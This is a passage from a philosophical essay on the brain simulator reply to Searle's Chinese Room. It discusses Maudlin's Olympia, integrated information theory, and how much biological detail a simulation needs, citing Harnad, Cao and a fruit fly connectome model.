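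This reply is convincing when applied to understanding. When we say the Chinese speaker understands the hamburger story, we are partly saying how she would answer questions that nobody asks her. Olympia alone would give the same answer whatever the question was, so it is natural to deny that it understands anything. A toothache seems different. Maudlin says a pain exists entirely in someone's feeling it, which makes it hard to see how it could depend on an idle machine nearby. His argument is therefore a bigger threat to computational theories of experience than to the brain simulator reply, which is about understanding Chinese.

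A functionalist might also object that Olympia and the Klaras don't have the same organization as one Klara. On the original input, the arm sets the troughs, and on any other input a different set of troughs takes over. Chalmers's definition requires a single part to play the same role throughout, and no trough does.

The objection excludes Olympia, but it doesn't exclude a simpler case that Chalmers mentions, in which someone blocks a connection that is idle at the moment. Suppose neuron N fires when A and C fire, whether or not B's synapse works. If someone disables that synapse while B is silent, every neuron does what it would have done anyway, although the organization has changed. Most people would say that this couldn't affect the speaker's headache. But if we can disable one idle connection without affecting her experience, we could presumably disable them all, and what remained would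 be rather like Olympia. Chalmers says that the problem needs a detailed treatment of its own. Until functionalists have one, they have to accept either that idle connections matter to experience or that some changes in organization don't affect it.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also implies that computation isn't enough for consciousness, but it doesn't share Maudlin's view that only activity matters. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its parts affect one another so that the whole has causes and effects within itself that would be lost if we divided it. Supporters measure this integration with a number called phi. Calculating phi requires knowing how each part would respond to every combination of states of the others, so a connection can affect phi even when it is silent.

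X and Y are integrated in this sense because each affects the other. Suppose an engineer instead builds a separate X and Y for each step, so that the first pair sets the second, the second sets the third, and so on. This "unfolded" circuit gives the same outputs as the original for as many steps as it has pairs. But the later pairs don't affect the earlier ones, so cutting the circuit in that direction loses nothing. The theory therefore gives the circuit as a whole a phi of zero.

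*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems of three units each. They behave alike and even go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but they are wired differently. In one, the connections run only from the first unit to the other two. That system splits into two smaller ones, with hardly any integration between them.

Under the theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. A region inside the conscious part of a brain isn't a second conscious being, and neither is a brain together with the chair its owner is sitting on. The rule would normally exclude the Chinese nation, just as it excludes the United States. It would also support Searle's argument about the pipes the man imagines. The imagined neurons would have to use the man's real ones, which already belong to a conscious system, so the rule would exclude a second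 mind.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to simulations. They consider pairs of simple systems in which one is a basic computer that simulates the other exactly. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a worked example:

| | Original system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of logic gates | 4 | 117 |
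| What it does | The original function | The same function |
| Phi of the whole | Above zero | Zero |
| What is integrated | All four gates together | Only fragments, such as the clock and memory registers |

The fragments would have the same causal structure whatever system the computer was simulating, so nothing in them matches the original. Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience, and that this holds whatever the simulated system does. According to the theory, a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

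If so, the brain simulator reply's parity claim fails for experience, but not because of the brain's chemistry. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain could be conscious as we are if its causal structure were similar enough. Water pipes with floats might also do quite well by this measure, since the tanks act on one another much as the neurons do. On this theory, Searle's water pipes could therefore have a better claim to consciousness than a supercomputer running the same simulation.

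Integrated information theory and Chalmers's account differ over which causal routes count. Over a full round of the simulation, the value for N depends on the values for A and C, which is enough for Chalmers's account. Integrated information theory starts with the physical components, and A's memory cell only holds its value until the processor fetches it, never acting directly on N's cell. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch predict that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many tiny systems with little integration, each working at the speed of the computer's clock.

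Tononi and Koch also compare the simulated brain with a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. This comparison has the same weakness as Searle's storm, because it doesn't show that consciousness is like gravity rather than like addition. The example of the 117 gates is a better argument, because it identifies something that the four-gate system has and the simulation lacks. Kanai and Ma say that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify such a difference. They claim only that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

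Searle rejected the theory, although it supports his view of computers. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) reports his objection that information exists only relative to an observer, while consciousness doesn't. This repeats his argument about the wall. Koch and Tononi answered that they use a different notion of information, which measures differences that make a difference to the system itself. Their answer seems adequate as far as it goes, because how one gate responds to another is as objective as how one tank fills another. But it doesn't settle whether such facts have anything to do with experience.

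### Objections to the theory

The result about the 117 gates shows what follows if integrated information theory is true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains, the theory starts from features it takes every experience to have and works out what a physical system must be like to account for them. One of these features is unity, but someone can agree that every experience is unified and still doubt that phi measures the right kind of unity.

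In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that phi can be very high in devices that nobody would consider conscious. A large array of simple logic gates that only checks data for errors could have a higher phi than a human brain. Tononi replied that a big enough grid of gates would be conscious. In Block's terms, the theory is chauvinistic in denying consciousness to computers and liberal in attributing it to such grids.

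The unfolded circuit answers every question just as the original does, including questions about its experience, so no test of behaviour could confirm that one is conscious and the other isn't. Critics have argued that theories of this kind must therefore be either false or untestable. Kanai and Ma reply that two systems can behave alike and be organized differently. In the original, holding a single part on fixes Y at every step, while in the unfolded circuit someone would have to hold a whole series of parts on. This shows that the difference in organization is real, but it doesn't show how anyone could find out whether that difference affects experience.

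Murray Shanahan criticizes what the theory implies about simulated brains in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), partly by extending the thought experiment in which neurons are gradually replaced. Under the theory, a patient could still be conscious after separate chips, connected as her neurons were, have replaced all of them. Surgeons then transfer the work of the chips, a few at a time, to one ordinary computer. The theory implies that her experience must break up at some point, but she goes on describing it as before. Defenders can accept this, since they think consciousness depends on what a system is and not on what it does. But they then have to accept that someone could be as wrong about her own experience as Chalmers's Joe.

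## How much of a brain a simulation must reproduce

Searle complained that the brain simulator is "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it reproduces the formal structure of neuron firings and leaves out the brain's causal properties. This could mean either that a simulation with more biological detail would understand Chinese, or that no simulation would, however detailed.

### Two readings of Searle's complaint

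Searle's wording suggests the first reading. If simulating firings means simulating the wrong things about the brain, a better simulation should be able to simulate the right ones. He also gave a chemical example in 1990. Certain kinds of thirst occur when a small molecule called angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Neuron N from the earlier examples has three weights and a threshold but no such molecule, so someone might conclude that a simulation needs these molecules too.

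But in the same article Searle says that a simulation of these molecules "accurate down to the last synapse" would no more be the real thing than a simulated car engine is. In 1980 he had already denied that any "purely formal model" could be sufficient for intentionality. So he holds the second view, and a more detailed program wouldn't satisfy him.

Not all of Searle's arguments support a claim that strong. The water pipes copy only the neuron firings. If they don't understand Chinese, the pattern of firings isn't enough for understanding, but someone could respond by adding more plumbing to represent the neurotransmitters. The Chinese Room supports the stronger claim, because the man can follow any program, even one that tracks every molecule in a Chinese speaker's head, and still know no Chinese. If his ignorance shows that the whole system doesn't understand, extra detail can't help.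 The systems reply denies that it shows this, and if that reply is right, the argument fails against coarse and detailed programs alike.

### Five levels of detail

A program could copy a Chinese speaker at any of these levels:

| Level | What the copy reproduces | Cases | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Her answers | A program that only has to pass Turing's test | How she arrives at them |
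| Psychological processes | Steps such as recalling a fact or drawing an inference | Block's system built to fit scientific psychology | Neurons |
| Firing patterns | Which neurons fire, and how strongly each affects the next | The brain simulator reply, the water pipes, the telephone version of the Chinese nation | Most of the chemistry |
| Synapses and chemical signalling | The release and spread of neurotransmitters and other signals | None of the main cases | The structure of individual molecules |
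| Molecules | Every molecule and its interactions | Dyer's very detailed program | The actual molecules |

Block's original nation falls between the first two levels, since its internal states needn't match the steps in her thinking. The brain simulator reply mentions synapses, but it belongs at the level of firing patterns because its program stores only the synapses' strengths.

Supporters of the reply need the program to get the firings right whatever question someone asks next, which partly determines how much detail it must include. Suppose a gas from a nearby cell lowers N's threshold from 4 to 3. Signals from A and B add up to 3, so N now fires when it would previously have stayed silent. A program that ignores the gas misses this firing, and enough mistakes of this kind would lead to wrong answers. The programmers therefore have to account for any chemistry that affects which neurons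 fire, but they need to include only its effect on the firing, which here they can represent by changing one number.

It's less clear which of these levels matters for understanding. In *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, a commentary on one of Searle's later papers, Hobbs distinguishes levels of description, which are useful ways of talking, from levels of organization, which exist in nature. He counts molecules, cells and organisms as levels of organization. Explaining plants as if they had intentions is only a level of description. It may once have been useful, but the biochemistry turned out to be simple enough to make such explanations unnecessary.

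Hobbs thought it was too early to say whether the mind really has a level of symbols and rules between neurons and intelligent behaviour, or whether that level is only a useful description. If the level is real, a program might understand stories without copying any neurons. Otherwise, supporters of computational theories have to turn to a lower level, such as the neurons simulated in the brain simulator reply. Hobbs objected that Searle recognized only neurons and conscious experience and gave no argument against the levels between them.

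More detail doesn't turn a simulation into the real thing. Dyer's program and the tiny spaceships in Block's story both simulate matter in at least molecular detail, but only the ships affect other things as real matter does, so a colonist can breathe the oxygen they form.

### Simulation and duplication

Searle distinguishes simulation from duplication. His examples include a simulated storm that leaves nobody wet, a computer that simulates digestion but can't digest a pizza, and a pool of ping-pong balls that model water molecules. Nobody would expect to get wet in that pool, because a model has only some of the features of what it models.

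*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* gives a more exact definition. It treats a scientific model as a mathematical structure and an interpretation, which specifies which measurable properties the variables represent and which causal processes the rules describe. One example models a forest fire on a grid, where 0 stands for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree and 2 for a burning tree. At each step, every 1 next to a 2 becomes a 2, and every 2 becomes a 0.

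A computer simulates the fire if its states match the numbers in the grid. To duplicate the fire, a system must also have the properties the numbers represent and work by the processes the rules describe, so it needs real trees that catch fire from the heat of their neighbours.

On this definition, whether something is a duplicate depends on the model. If the variables in a model of N represent the voltage across a cell membrane, a water tank with a float only simulates N. If the model requires only that some parts make another part active, the tank duplicates N. The paper also argues that duplicating a brain's causal powers must mean duplicating only those relevant to the phenomenon in question, since duplicating all of them would require copying the Chinese speaker's memories and emotions too. Searle could accept this, but he and the functionalists would still disagree about which powers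 are relevant to understanding.

Some engineers already build hardware that is more like a neuron than an ordinary program is. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a circuit from 1991 that responds to an electric current with the same pattern of pulses as a cortical neuron. In 2020, another group connected an artificial device to living cells that release the neurotransmitter dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. The paper suggests that some such chips could duplicate neural structures relative to simple models of them. This doesn't show that the chips would understand anything, but it suggests that a real brain and a program on an ordinary computer aren't the only options to consider.

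### Is understanding more like rain or like arithmetic?

Dyer and Copeland pointed out that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, unlike a simulated storm, which isn't a real storm. If understanding is like calculation in this respect, a good enough simulation of a Chinese speaker would understand Chinese.

Searle grants that his adding machine can calculate, but he says it has no intentionality. A computer that prints "4" when asked to add 2 and 2 doesn't know that "4" means four. He believes that a simulation can reproduce getting the right sum but not thinking about numbers. Pointing to calculators isn't enough to refute him, because he already accepts that they calculate.

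Nobody can drink simulated milk, but someone can read a simulated speaker's answer about the hamburger and learn what happened in the story. This difference makes understanding look more like arithmetic. But Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, warns against this sort of inference. An answer can be spoken aloud or displayed on a screen, but this shows only that the *output* can take different forms, not that the process behind it can. For example, a photocopier and a scribe can produce the same page, but only the scribe reads it.

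Biologists who tested this by experiment would face the same problem as the doctors who replace neurons with chips. If they changed the chemistry of the speaker's synapses while all her neurons kept firing as before, she would insist that she understood, whether or not she did.

A theory of understanding with independent support would be better evidence. It would have to explain, for example, how children learn what words mean and why some people with dementia can read aloud words they no longer understand. If the best theory explained all this by how representations affect one another, whatever they were made of, that would be a reason to think understanding is like arithmetic. If the theory also needed a particular chemical process for more than carrying signals, understanding would be more like digestion. Nobody has a theory that settles this, and the examples of rain and arithmetic don't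 settle it either.

### Harnad's aeroplane and thermostat

Stevan Harnad agrees with Searle that simulating something isn't the same as producing it, but he thinks Searle underestimates what a simulation can do. He imagines that engineers had computers before they had aeroplanes. They put everything they know about lift and drag into a program, use it to test designs, and build the best one. If that aeroplane flies, the simulation had captured the relevant principles of flight, though the program itself does not fly.

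Harnad calls the aeroplane an implementation, meaning a physical device that works by the principles in the simulation. He isn't using the word in its usual sense, in which a computer implements a program by running it.

On Harnad's view, a complete simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain would contain the principles needed to build a mind, but running it on an ordinary computer wouldn't by itself produce one. A device built from those principles might not need neurons. Harnad compares brains with hearts, which engineers can make from artificial materials, and thinks there may be ways to build a brain without its biochemistry. He agrees with Searle about the simulated brain but is much less inclined to think that the chemistry matters.

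His example of a thermostat makes the disagreement with strong AI clearer. A program can simulate a thermostat by comparing one number, the "temperature", with another and outputting 1 when the furnace should come on. A working heating system also needs a real thermometer and furnace. But a computer can do the comparing in the real system too, because that part only has to compare numbers.

Supporters of the brain simulator reply think understanding is like the comparison, while Harnad thinks much of the mind is more like the thermometer. He argues that symbols get their meaning through the senses, and that sensory processes continue beyond the eyes and ears, because the brain contains several internal maps that preserve some of the layout of the eye or the skin. Unlike symbols, whose shapes are arbitrary, these maps resemble what they represent.

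Harnad's opponents can reply that a computer can store such a map as a table of numbers that preserves all the relations between its points. Harnad would say that this only simulates the map. He may be right that a mind needs real sensory processes, but his aeroplane example doesn't show this, because thinking could be more like comparing temperatures than like flying.

### What neurons do besides fire

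Cao questions whether a chip or a water tank could do everything a neuron does. According to her paper, neuroscientists have found many kinds of brain activity that don't fit the simple picture of neurons sending one another pulses:

- Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons produce, can spread through the surrounding tissue and affect cells without crossing a synapse.
- Cells called astrocytes help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.
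- Parts of a dendrite can produce local pulses and release neurotransmitter without affecting the rest of the neuron.
- ATP, a molecule that cells use as a source of energy, also carries signals between them.

Her argument, put briefly, goes like this:

1. To have a brain's functional organization, a system must reproduce the causal relations among the brain's parts, including how they change one another over time.
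2. In a brain, these relations involve gases, astrocytes and metabolism as well as firings.
3. The more functions a part has to perform at once, the fewer materials can perform all of them.
4. So a system with a brain's functional organization may have to be made of much the same material as a brain.

Step 3 is plausible in simpler cases. Someone can make a key from brass, steel or plastic, because it only has to turn a lock. Blood is much harder to replace because it has to carry oxygen, fight infection, clot when necessary and flow through very narrow vessels.

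This is a problem for the replacement thought experiments. A chip in N's place might fire when A and C do, but it would also have to respond to nitric oxide, exchange signals with astrocytes and change its connections as the speaker learned. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reports a similar objection to Chalmers from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who says a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". Cao's own claim is about whether other materials could have a brain's organization, and she leaves open whether the same organization would always bring the same experience.

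Peter Godfrey-Smith also doubts that minds can easily exist in very different materials. He emphasizes metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps cells going, and large-scale electrical rhythms across the brain. A computer could calculate the course of such a rhythm without having one itself. The forum post *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* mentions the brain's electric field, which can affect neurons without synapses. It discusses the reply that a network could model this through its connections, but expresses doubt that the result would be equivalent to a brain.

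Unlike Searle, Cao remains a functionalist. She thinks the material matters because of what it does, and argues that functionalism doesn't have to include multiple realizability. If she is right, the water pipes and the Chinese nation don't have a brain's full functional organization, so our intuitions about them aren't good evidence against functionalism. But this defence doesn't help strong AI, which requires the right program to be sufficient for a mind in any material that can run it.

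### How functionalists can answer

Most functionalists want to keep multiple realizability, and they can object to the demand that a system reproduce everything the brain does. Many of the brain's processes keep its cells alive, and these may be no more a part of understanding a story than the lungs are, even though no one could understand stories for long without lungs. Cao is optimistic about machines that reproduce very specific abilities under restricted conditions. But a conversation in which someone can ask about anything isn't very restricted, so her concession may not cover the Chinese speaker.

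People understand Chinese even though no two speakers have exactly the same synapses and each speaker's brain chemistry changes from hour to hour. In a passage that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta compares the patterns that matter in living systems with the spiral of a tornado, which stays the same while air moves through it. The variation in speakers' brains is a good reason to doubt that every molecule matters, but all these brains are living, so it doesn't show that a chip or a computer could understand Chinese too.

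A functionalist can also add the missing processes to the simulation, as the programmers did with the gas that lowered N's threshold. Cao replies that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a huge amount of computing. A molecular simulation of a whole brain might therefore be physically impossible in the time and space available. This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to build a machine that converses at normal speed. But unless speed is itself part of understanding, it doesn't show that such a program would fail to understand if someone ran it slowly.

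### A simulated fruit fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the brain of an adult fruit fly in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Their model has 127,400 neurons, and they took its wiring from a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the about 50 million synaptic connections between them. Researchers had made the map from electron microscope images.

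Each neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. It works somewhat like N, but its inputs can add up over time. Its voltage starts at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage, depending on how many synapses connect them and which neurotransmitter they probably use. The effect then leaks away. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to −52. By the model's equations, a resting neuron would fire if signals arrived through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. The researchers adjusted only one physical value, the strength of a single synapse, and took the others from earlier work.

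They made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and checked whether this made MN9 fire, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then tested predictions on living flies, using flies with genetic changes that let light switch on particular types of neuron. For 106 types, they compared whether the model's MN9 fired with whether the proboscis moved:

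| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Most types had no effect, so always predicting "no movement" would still have been right about 92 of them, or 87 per cent. Of all 164 predictions the researchers tested, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Without these 106, the figure was 84 per cent.

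Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted instead that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Both predictions were correct.

The model leaves out the shapes of the neurons, their spontaneous firing, the fly's internal state, and neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules that can act over long distances. These omissions may explain some of its mistakes. For example, it wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Usnea was neither necessary nor sufficient for extending the proboscis. When the researchers reduced the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that it relies on neuropeptides.

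Even the fly model gives some support to Cao's view, since a model based on wiring and firing can go wrong where other chemical signals matter. But the fly model also got much right without those signals, and researchers could try adding them.

The biotechnology company Eon says it has since connected a version of the model to a simulated fly body, as reported in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*. The model leaves out much of the fly's brain, so "upload" is a strong word for it.

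### From flies to people

The summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines an emulation as a model that aims to match a brain's components and internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Researchers can choose that level according to what they want to predict, but their choice doesn't determine how much detail a simulation needs in order to understand.

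According to the overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main obstacle to brain emulation is a lack of good experimental data, and nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. It describes faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.

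Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that even a wiring map of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human brain emulation is probably a few decades away.

None of these projects tests whether a simulation understands anything. The experiments on flies compare a model's firings with an animal's movements and neural activity, and the 2025 report sets aside questions about consciousness. If researchers emulated a Chinese speaker's brain and the emulation answered every question as she would, they would have built the machine described in the brain simulator reply. Searle granted in 1980 that such a machine was possible, but still denied that it would understand Chinese.
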